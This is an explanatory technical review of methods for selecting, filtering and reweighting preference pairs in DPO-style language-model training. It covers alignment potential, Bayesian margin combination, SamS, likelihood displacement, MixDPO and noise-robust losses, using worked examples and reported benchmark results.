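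That reasoning supports a formula without the absolute values, in which a negative implicit margin would increase the score. Huang, Wu and colleagues added the absolute values to guard against errors by the reward model. In one of their examples, a prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the passage does not say, which it doesn't. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct refusal, while the language model's implicit margin favored the refusal by 5.5. The pair scores 11.7 without absolute values, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and 0.7 with them, below the average of about 1.3.

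To check this more broadly, they selected the top tenth of pairs with each version of the formula and had GPT-4 judge 1,000 from each selection. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often on the pairs that the absolute version selected. The drawback is that the formula also gives a low score to pairs that the reward model gets right and the language model gets badly wrong.

Four invented pairs show how the formula works, assuming that the two measures are already on the same scale:

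| Pair | External gap | Implicit margin | Score without absolute values | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, not yet learned | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B: clear, already learned | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: near-tie | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D: clear to the judge, strongly misranked | 5 | −4 | 9 | 1 |

Alignment potential ranks the pairs in the order A, D, B, C. Pairs A and C have almost the same implicit margin, so a rule that keeps small margins would treat them alike. But A has a far higher alignment potential because the judge gives its two responses clearly different scores.

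DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training, so Huang, Wu and colleagues used SimPO's length-normalized reward instead. An "already learned" pair is therefore one whose two responses have very different per-token probabilities in the starting model. The researchers divided the external gap and the implicit margin by their standard deviations and balanced the two with a weight, α, chosen from five values between 0.25 and 5. With a small α, the rule selects mostly by external gap, and with a large α, mostly by small implicit margin.

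They tested the rule on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. Each model had written its own responses to UltraFeedback's prompts, and a reward model had picked the best and worst. The researchers kept 40% of the pairs, about 24,000, and trained mainly with SimPO. Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat selecting a random 40% by 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate on Llama and 6.2 on Gemma, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. It also beat selection by external gap alone and by small implicit margin alone. Alignment potential won again in one further test, which used DPO on Gemma. Comparing against a random subset of equal size is more convincing than comparing against the full dataset, although random selection has no α to tune.

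The gains varied more when the models also wrote new prompts. Each model trained on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 more pairs. These extra pairs either were selected by alignment potential from prompts the model had written or came from 10,000 more UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the selected pairs led to a higher length-controlled win rate than the additional UltraFeedback pairs, by 0.2 points on Llama and 1.3 on Gemma. With SimPO, the lead was 8 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Gemma.

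Huang, Wu and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest shortfall takes less than half as many steps as random sampling to reach a given error. But the proof doesn't cover the rule they use, because it assumes that the true rewards are known and keeps the sign of the implicit margin when measuring the shortfall, so a pair such as D would come first.

### Keeping pairs on which both measures agree

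Deng, Zhong and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, combine the same two kinds of measure but keep pairs for which both are large. They convert each margin m into a probability that the label is right, using a straight line between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

p = ( clip(m, L, U) − L ) / ( U − L )

The clip function replaces any margin outside the limits with the nearest limit. They then combine the probabilities with Bayes' rule, assuming that the sources are independent once the true preference is known. For two sources the result is

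P = p₁p₂ / [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ]

They set L to −2 and choose U from the data. If U were 6 for both measures, the four invented pairs would score:

| Pair | p from external gap | p from implicit margin | Combined probability | Rank here | Rank by alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, not yet learned | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 2 | 1 |
| B: clear, already learned | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1 | 3 |
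| C: near-tie | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 3 | 4 |
| D: clear to the judge, strongly misranked | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With these limits, the straight line maps a margin of zero to a probability of 0.25, so a model with no preference counts as evidence that the label is wrong. This is why pair A does worse. Its label looks less reliable only because the scoring model has not learned it. If zero were mapped to 0.5, a model with no preference would leave the judge's verdict unchanged.

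Deng, Zhong and colleagues justify the preference for large margins by arguing that noise causes "parameter shrinkage", which pulls the estimated reward difference towards zero. Suppose the true reward difference between two responses is 3, so the chosen one should win 95% of the time. Now add noise that raises the difference to 5 half the time and lowers it to 1 the other half. The win probabilities become 99% and 73%, which average 86%. A model that fits this average will estimate a difference of about 1.8 instead of 3. With enough noise, the model would learn no preference at all.

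Selecting pairs with large measured margins has the opposite effect. The noise in those pairs tends to favour the chosen response, so the model overestimates the difference, and the two errors partly cancel. Deng, Zhong and colleagues note that if the selected pairs are perfectly separable, the estimates can keep growing, so training needs regularization or early stopping. They saw signs of this when they trained two models, one 7B and one 8B, on large-margin pairs with β at 0.01. The models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their AlpacaEval 2 results fell by more than 10 points.

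Shrinkage is also a weaker reason for selection than reversed labels are. If noise shrank every reward difference by the same proportion, the ranking of responses would not change, and the trained policy would be the one that clean data produces with a larger β. A developer could correct that by lowering β and keep all the data, but changing β does not repair reversed labels.

On AlpacaEval 2, Deng, Zhong and colleagues compared subsets of 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of each dataset. The length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B were:

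| Selection | Base, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | Base, Llama's own responses | Instruct, Llama's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest external gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| Both combined | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Full dataset | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

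The combined rule came first in all four columns, but most of the improvement came from choosing large margins of either kind. Combining them added only 0.2 to 1.3 points to the better single measure. The main benefit may be reliability, because the better single measure depends on the dataset and a developer doesn't know in advance which it will be. The difference was much larger on the TL;DR summaries, where the combined rule reached 83.3%, compared with 66.3% for external gaps and 30.8% for implicit margins.

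After length correction, the gains over the full dataset ranged from 0.2 points on Qwen 2.5 14B to 8.0 on Mistral 7B, a wider spread than the headline range of 3 to 8 points.

### A clear pair the model has already learned

Both rules rank pair A above pair C, so both favour clear differences over near-ties. They disagree most about pair B, whose label looks right and whose preference the model already shares. Huang, Wu and colleagues would drop it because the model has little left to learn from it, while Deng, Zhong and colleagues would keep it because it is reliable. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that DPO converges faster on pairs where both the reward and the policy's probabilities strongly favour the same response. This supports keeping pair B, although faster convergence does not necessarily produce a better final model.

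Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "learned". Deng, Zhong and colleagues score pairs with a small model that has had some preference training, then train a different copy or a larger model from scratch. For that new model, pair B starts with a margin of zero and the same gradient factor as any other pair. Its high score shows that a model can learn the preference from a little training on other pairs, not that the new model already has it. Huang, Wu and colleagues measure the starting probabilities of the model they are about to train, so a large margin describes that same model.

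The amount of data may matter too. Pair B could help a model that trains on 6,000 pairs, because the model has to learn the main preferences in the dataset from some of them. Among 24,000 pairs, Pair B is more likely to repeat what the model has already learned from other pairs.

No direct comparison settles which rule is better, although the two teams came close to running one. Both trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same public dataset of the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model called PairRM, and each found that its own rule worked best. But one team kept 40% of the pairs and trained with SimPO, while the other kept 10% and used DPO. Comparing the rules with the same loss and subset size would take only a few training runs.

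### The middle moves during training

Which pairs are of middling difficulty depends on the stage of training. As the model learns, some margins rise and others fall, and a pair that was useful early on may no longer be. A ranking made only once, before training, can therefore go out of date.

Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, tracked the losses of 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that the pairs' relative difficulty shifted. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that different models learn pairs in a similar order, because each pair still goes from unlearned to learned at some point within a run.

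Their method, SamS, chooses pairs again at every step:

1. The policy processes a batch of 64 pairs and calculates the DPO loss on each.
2. A small neural network, the scheduler, reads the policy's internal activations and predicts how useful each pair would be.
3. The policy trains on the 32 pairs with the highest predictions.
4. The next batch's losses show how well the choice worked, and the scheduler learns from them.

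A second small network estimates the error in the scheduler's predictions, so the method sometimes tries pairs whose value is uncertain. The scheduler needs no extra passes through the language model because it reuses calculations that DPO already performs. Training took about as long as ordinary DPO and used 18% less memory.

Like the rules above, SamS uses two measures, but it does not aim for the middle of a difficulty ranking. Part of its target is the fall in average loss from one batch to the next. The rest rewards pairs that the model can already tell apart by a large implicit margin, but whose chosen response has a low probability under the current policy.

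As a control, Huang, Ban and colleagues trained on a random half of every batch. On Mistral 7B Instruct, SamS had a length-controlled win rate of 33.6%, compared with 25.2% for the random half and 26.8% for ordinary DPO. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the figures were 42.2%, 37.5% and 40.3%. The raw win rate on Mistral rose from 23.8% to 36.2%, a larger gain than in the length-controlled rate, so longer answers probably account for some of it.

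They also ran Selective DPO on Llama, where its win rate was 41.7%, close to that of SamS. It took at least six hours instead of 2.4 because of its scoring models. Its lead over ordinary DPO was only 1.4 points, far smaller than Gao and colleagues had reported for a different version of Llama 3. Keeping the easiest half of the pairs and then using SamS to select 75% of each batch raised the win rate to 46.5%. Removing the hardest pairs permanently and selecting among the rest during training may therefore work better together than either does alone, though this is a single result on one model.

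Other methods rescore less often. SeRA recalculates every pair's implicit margin between rounds of training. Huang, Wu and colleagues use the latest policy in each round to write new responses and calculate alignment potential, and their Llama models kept improving with more rounds. Deng, Zhong and colleagues also generate new pairs each round but train their implicit scoring model only once. After three rounds, keeping 5,000 of every 20,000 pairs gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, compared with 44.5% for keeping them all, which suggests that an old scoring model can remain useful for new pairs.

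None of these experiments isolates the value of rescoring. A test of that would apply the same selection rule twice, once with scores fixed at the start and once with scores updated during training. RHO-loss would suit this test because the held-out losses from Selective DPO's scoring models could supply one term of its formula, and each ordinary forward pass could supply the other.

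## Whether the hardest pairs are mislabelled or informative

Discarding the pairs with the highest loss makes sense if their labels are wrong, but if the labels are right, it may remove the preferences the model most needs to learn. The loss does not distinguish these cases, because a mislabelled pair and a correctly labelled but difficult pair can have the same loss.

### Four reasons for a high loss

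The simplest explanation for a hard pair is that its labels are the wrong way round. Gao and colleagues print the three pairs from Argilla's dpo-mix-7k on which Mistral 7B had the highest held-out loss, and they describe two of them as incorrectly labelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only punctuates the line, while the chosen response adds a long description of the coast. In the other, the prompt is a multiple-choice question. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is a gushing message about the World Cup that never picks an option. In the dataset's easiest pairs, the gushing response is the rejected one, so a model trained on the rest of the data will strongly favour "Yes." here, contrary to the label.

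A pair may also be a near-tie, such as two polite refusals of the same dangerous request, in which case the label is arbitrary rather than reversed. The loss on a near-tie should be close to 0.693, but it can be much higher if the model has learned an irrelevant preference, such as one for longer answers, that conflicts with the label.

Some pairs are labelled correctly but are too hard for the model to judge. In one of Gao and colleagues' moderately hard examples, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response gives the right total, and the rejected one gives a total about a tenth as large. A model that cannot do the addition has to judge the answers by their style.

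Finally, a pair may be hard because its label, though correct, contradicts a habit the model has learned. Suppose a user asks why Einstein failed mathematics at school. The chosen response points out that he didn't, and the rejected one invents reasons. If the chosen responses in most other pairs accept the user's premise, a scoring model will rank the invented reasons higher. Held-out loss reveals only habits that preference training has created or strengthened, because the margin measures change from the reference model. A habit that predates preference training shows up in the raw ranking of the two responses.

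A pair of any of these kinds could have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13, so those values can't distinguish a reversed label from the other kinds. Only the reversed label is noise, and correcting a habit may be the reason the developer is training on preferences at all.

### Flipping and smoothing the labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether hard pairs hurt performance because they are mislabelled. They sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

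On UltraFeedback they tried two gentler corrections. In guided flipping, the reward model ArmoRM decided which labels to reverse. In label smoothing, the loss treated every label as having a 60% chance of being right. The win rates were:

| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
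| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| DPO with guided flipping | 15.4% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2% | 10.2% | 17.7% | 15.7% |

Guided flipping improved every figure, but by less than a point. In the same comparison, Selective DPO reached 27.1% on Mistral. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs are not necessarily data errors.

Neither correction is a strong test of whether the hardest pairs are mislabelled. Smoothing treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabelled, however hard it is. Guided flipping depends on ArmoRM's judgement, which is probably least reliable on the hardest pairs.

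### What the failed flipping rules out

Flipping every label in a group is a less reliable test than it seems. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and the hardest 2,000 pairs contain 600 of the mistakes.

| What the developer does | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Discards the hardest 2,000 | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
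| Flips the hardest 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% |

In this dataset, a hard pair is six times as likely to be mislabelled as any other pair. Discarding the hard pairs halves the noise but also removes 1,400 correctly labelled pairs. Flipping their labels makes the data much worse, because it corrects 600 labels and spoils 1,400.

Flipping labels reduces noise only if more than half of them were wrong, so the failure of Gao and colleagues' test is evidence that most of the hardest 40% of pairs are not mislabelled. Many of them could still be mislabelled, and noise could still contribute to the harm.

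Testing a group as large as the hardest 40% can also miss a concentration of mistakes among the very hardest pairs. If 70% of labels were wrong in the hardest 5% of a dataset and 10% were wrong in the next 35%, only 17.5% of the labels in the whole group would be wrong. Reversing them all would do damage, even though reversing just the hardest 5% would help. In Gao and colleagues' examples, the very hardest pairs had wrong labels and pairs about 60% of the way up the ranking had correct ones, which fits this pattern. Repeating the test with the hardest 5%, 10% and 20% would show where the mistakes are.

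The larger drop on UltraFeedback, the noisier dataset, also suggests that wrong labels do part of the damage.

### Who has checked the labels

The direct way to find out whether high-loss pairs are mislabelled or informative is to have people relabel a random sample of them. Gao et al. and Pang et al. instead print a few examples, which show that both kinds exist but not how common each is.

*RE-PO* (2025), which introduces a method for estimating how reliable each label is, also relies on case studies. In one UltraFeedback pair, the prompt requires only a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen response begins with the correct number, 13, but then adds invented problems with answers, many of them wrong. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was right. That seems sensible, but a few hand-picked examples cannot show how often the method gives such low scores to correct labels.

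Lin, Lu and colleagues' check of HH-RLHF comes closest to an audit, but GPT-4 judged the pairs, and a small absolute reward difference is not the same as a high loss.

A useful audit would show each rater the two responses in random order, hide the existing label, and allow a tie. It would mix high-loss pairs with ordinary ones so that raters could not guess which were suspected of being mislabelled. A sample of 400 high-loss pairs would give an estimate of the share of wrong labels accurate to within about five percentage points. Arithmetic and translation pairs would need raters with the right skills, because a pair that is too hard for the model may also be too hard for an unskilled rater.

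### When similar responses make the loss harmful

Another view is that the labels are mostly correct and the DPO loss handles some hard pairs badly. DPO raises the chosen response's probability only relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The lost probability may go to responses that nobody compared.

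*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) describes an extreme case in which a model initially gives two responses a 50% probability each, and its only training pair favours the first. The model can then minimize the DPO loss by giving the first response 10%, the second 0% and an unseen third response 90%.

Displacement is more likely when the two responses are similar. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and each possible next token as another list. The better a token's list matches the hidden embedding, the more probable the token. Training on a pair shifts the hidden embedding towards the chosen token's list and away from the rejected token's. Whatever the two lists share cancels out, so the shift follows only their difference. A quite different token may match that difference better than the chosen token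 does.

Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 85% of the time, "Yes" 10% and "Never" 5%. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" cancels the negative meaning that the two words share. What remains is a shift away from emphatic denial, which in this invented case multiplies the odds of "Yes" against "No" by 20 and divides those of "Never" by 20:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 85% | 30% |
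| Never (rejected) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes (in no pair) | 10% | 70% |

The chosen answer is now about 340 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model now usually gives the opposite of the answer it was trained to give.

Razin and colleagues found that training a language model to prefer one answer over another can make the preferred answer less likely. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers and averaged the results over ten prompts. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. Every label was correct, so mislabelling cannot explain the result.

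For longer responses, they derived a similarity score that uses the model being trained. Let a be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response's tokens and b the same sum for the rejected response. The score, called CHES, is

CHES = a · b − a · a = a · (b − a)

A higher score predicts more displacement. The dot product a · b grows as the two responses' embeddings point in more similar directions and as the rejected response gets longer, so Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-corrected version. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset and no preference training.

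The test was to train models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

In the most worrying result, DPO training meant only to make a model refuse unsafe prompts made it refuse them less often. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama 3 8B Instruct and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. More than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on these prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

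Picking the winner of those tied pairs at random gave similar results, so the damage did not depend on which refusal was labelled the winner. This may help explain why flipping labels failed for Gao and colleagues, because if two similar responses cause displacement in either order, reversing their labels does not make the pair safe.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores raised the refusal rate, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also kept the refusal rate from dropping, but raised it less than filtering did. These results support using the model being trained to select pairs, although the filter selected them by the similarity of their responses, not by the loss.

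### Training near-ties with a different loss

In MixDPO, published in February 2026, Pang and colleagues apply this explanation to ordinary chat data. They compared three groups of UltraFeedback pairs and found that DPO did worst on the group with the narrowest rating gaps. They attribute this to likelihood displacement, a fall in the chosen response's own probability, but the win rates, training losses and margins they report cannot confirm it because none of these measures that probability.

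Instead of applying DPO to the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5, MixDPO fine-tunes the model on their chosen responses. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results were:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
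| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 20.5% |

MixDPO came first in every comparison except Arena-Hard with Llama, where it came last by a clear margin. Raising the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to fine-tuning, cut Llama's length-controlled win rate to 3.8%.

Other results in the paper cast doubt on displacement as the explanation. If displacement were the main problem, losses designed to prevent it should help. Pang and colleagues tried three such losses on Llama, and all had length-controlled win rates between 4.2% and 4.6%, less than half of DPO's. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave a win rate of 8.1%, also below DPO's. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where the probability may move to other good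 answers.

Pairs with narrow rating gaps may not contain similar responses. Pang and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure the distance between the two responses in each pair, and found that the distance tended to be larger when the rating gap was narrower. They call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to the embedding model, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 often gave similar ratings to quite different answers.

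It is also unclear what the fine-tuning stage teaches. Fine-tuning Llama on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without DPO, gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%, so these responses are not good examples in general. In another test, Pang and colleagues moved the hardest tenth of pairs into the DPO stage and fine-tuned on the next-hardest tenth instead. The win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. They present this as evidence of robustness to bad ratings, but the swap removed the whole gain over DPO. The drop suggests that the choice of pairs matters, though the swap changed both stages at once. A better control would keep the original DPO stage and fine-tune on 7,387 chosen responses picked at random.

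MixDPO measures difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings, so its results are mainly about near-ties. A pair with a reversed label or a sum that the model cannot do may still have a wide gap, and MixDPO would then train on it with DPO.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Some methods keep every pair and change the loss to allow for mistakes. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is the label smoothing that Gao and colleagues tried. If ε is the assumed share of wrong labels, its loss is

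−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces another loss, rDPO, which subtracts the reversed term and rescales the result:

[ −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels are flipped at random and ε is right, the average of this loss over the noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. Differentiating both formulas gives the factors that replace DPO's σ(−m). With ε at 0.1, they are:

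| Implicit margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

cDPO stops increasing a margin at about 2.2, where the implied probability that the label is right reaches 90%, and pushes larger margins back down. This prevents the model from becoming too sure of any label. Neither loss singles out suspicious pairs, however, and a badly misranked pair keeps a large factor under both.

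Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), reduces the weight of misranked pairs. With its default setting, it multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(m), where m is the pair's margin, and divides by the batch average. At a margin of −4, σ(m) is 0.018, so the pair has almost no influence. This resembles discarding high-loss pairs, except that a pair can regain its influence if the model later ranks its responses in the labelled order.

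*Provably Robust DPO* reports that rDPO had significantly better win rates than DPO and cDPO, including in a test of Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 as the judge. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares more methods on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, after flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random. cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance but did not stop it. Dr. DPO was the best of the older methods, but the paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the current margins, did better.

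Random flips affect easy and hard pairs at the same rate, but real labelling mistakes are probably more common when the two responses are close in quality. A loss with one error rate for all pairs would then discount the labels on easy pairs too much and those on close pairs too little. Good results with random flips are therefore consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that smoothing barely helped on UltraFeedback's natural labels.

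### What a filter may remove

Held-out loss measures disagreement with the rest of the dataset, so a filter based on it will tend to remove whatever is rare. A small calculation in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The model starts with all three equally likely and has a single adjustable number, which raises the first response's probability as it lowers the second's.

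The training data has 50 comparisons between the first and third responses, and only five for each of the other two pairings. DPO moves the model towards the first response, and the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 21%. With ten comparisons of each kind, it rises to 48%. The paper attributes this sensitivity to the DPO loss and proposes a modified version, but the example also shows what a loss filter would do.

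With β set to 1, which reproduces the paper's figures, the loss after training on the unbalanced data is 1.17 for pairs where the second response is preferred to the first, 0.91 where the second is preferred to the third, and 0.51 where the first is preferred to the third. A filter that removes the pairs with the highest loss would start with those that favour the second response, which is the best of the three. These pairs are all correctly labelled, and the data needed more of them.

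Filtering can also remove useful refusals for the same reason. If 98% of the pairs in a dataset favour full, helpful answers, the few in which the right response is to decline will look like labelling errors. Not every pair about refusals should be kept, since pairs with two refusals did harm in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but those that contrast a refusal with a dangerous answer are worth keeping. Gao and colleagues tested their models trained on filtered data for knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, which would not reveal whether the models had become less likely to refuse.

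Filtering out the hardest pairs may also remove corrections of confident errors. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, is a rough check for this. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Selective DPO scored 1.2 points below DPO on Mistral, 2.1 below on Llama and 2.3 below on Gemma, but 2.9 above on Qwen. When it kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, it scored 4.1 points above DPO on Mistral. The evidence is too mixed to show that the filter removes useful corrections, but the result depends on the cutoff.

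Mistral's steep fall on GSM8K after Selective DPO did not recur when Pang and colleagues reran the method. Mistral scored 28.5% after Selective DPO, close to its 30.5% after DPO. After MixDPO it scored 38.5%, the same as before preference training. Their scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, training on the chosen responses of hard pairs seems not to harm performance in mathematics.

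Pang and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues' study as evidence that removing difficult pairs harms DPO on tasks related to trustworthiness. That study did not measure difficulty. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, in which each response has a label for whether it is safe, and removed pairs according to those labels:

| Training pairs | Share of safe answers | Helpfulness score |
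|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing pairs of two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe responses made the model safer still but much less helpful, probably because it removed every example that taught helpfulness. The researchers had labelled the more helpful response as chosen only when both were safe, and otherwise chose the safer one. The study is a reason for caution about filters that delete a whole category of pairs, but it doesn't support conclusions about pairs that are hard for the model.

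A developer can guard against this by ranking pairs within categories instead of across the whole dataset, so that mathematics, refusals and minority languages each lose the same share of pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* shows that the category labels can be produced automatically. It tags each pair with its task, language and safety, among other things, and uses a reward model to check the order of the two responses. A developer who doesn't rank by category could still count the tags before and after filtering to see which kinds of pairs were removed.

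### When a model decides which labels to believe

Using the model's own judgement to find wrong labels can make its mistakes permanent. Suppose a method assumes that 90% of labels are right, then uses Bayes' rule to update that figure for each pair with the model's implied probability. For a pair with a margin of −2, the estimated chance that the label is right is 55%. If the method reduces the pair's weight accordingly, other pairs may push its margin down to −4, where the estimate falls to 14%. The label then has even less influence, although there is no new evidence against it.

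Giving less weight to pairs that disagree with the model is the right behaviour when those pairs are mislabelled. But if a label is correct and contradicts a bad habit of the model, reducing its weight keeps the model from learning the correction. The usual training metrics will not reveal this problem, because loss falls and reward accuracy rises either way.

The risk that a model will reinforce its own errors is greatest for methods that reweight pairs during training, such as RE-PO and Dr. DPO, or that select pairs again in each round, such as SeRA. Selective DPO avoids this feedback loop by scoring each pair once, with models that have not trained on it. It can still discard correct labels for a minority of pairs. Its scoring models all learn from the same dataset, so averaging their scores does not remove the biases they share.

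Gao and colleagues report that Selective DPO's implicit rewards ranked test pairs more accurately than DPO's. This is mildly reassuring, but overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on a rare kind of pair falls, so a developer would need to measure accuracy separately for each kind. Like Selective DPO, RHO-loss tends to exclude correct labels that contradict the rest of the data, because those labels have a high held-out loss.

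Evidence from outside the model can help identify which hard pairs are mislabelled. In the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, suppose an independent judge checks only the hardest 2,000 and is right about 80% of them. It will reject 480 of the 600 wrong labels and 280 of the 1,400 right ones. Discarding those 760 pairs leaves 9,240, of which 5.6% are mislabelled. Discarding all 2,000 would leave a slightly cleaner dataset but lose 1,400 correctly labelled pairs instead of 280.

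An accuracy of 80% on hard pairs is optimistic, and the calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A judge that shares the model's bias toward long answers will confirm the errors that bias causes. People could check a sample of the judge's decisions, starting with the pairs where the judge and the model both disagree with the label.
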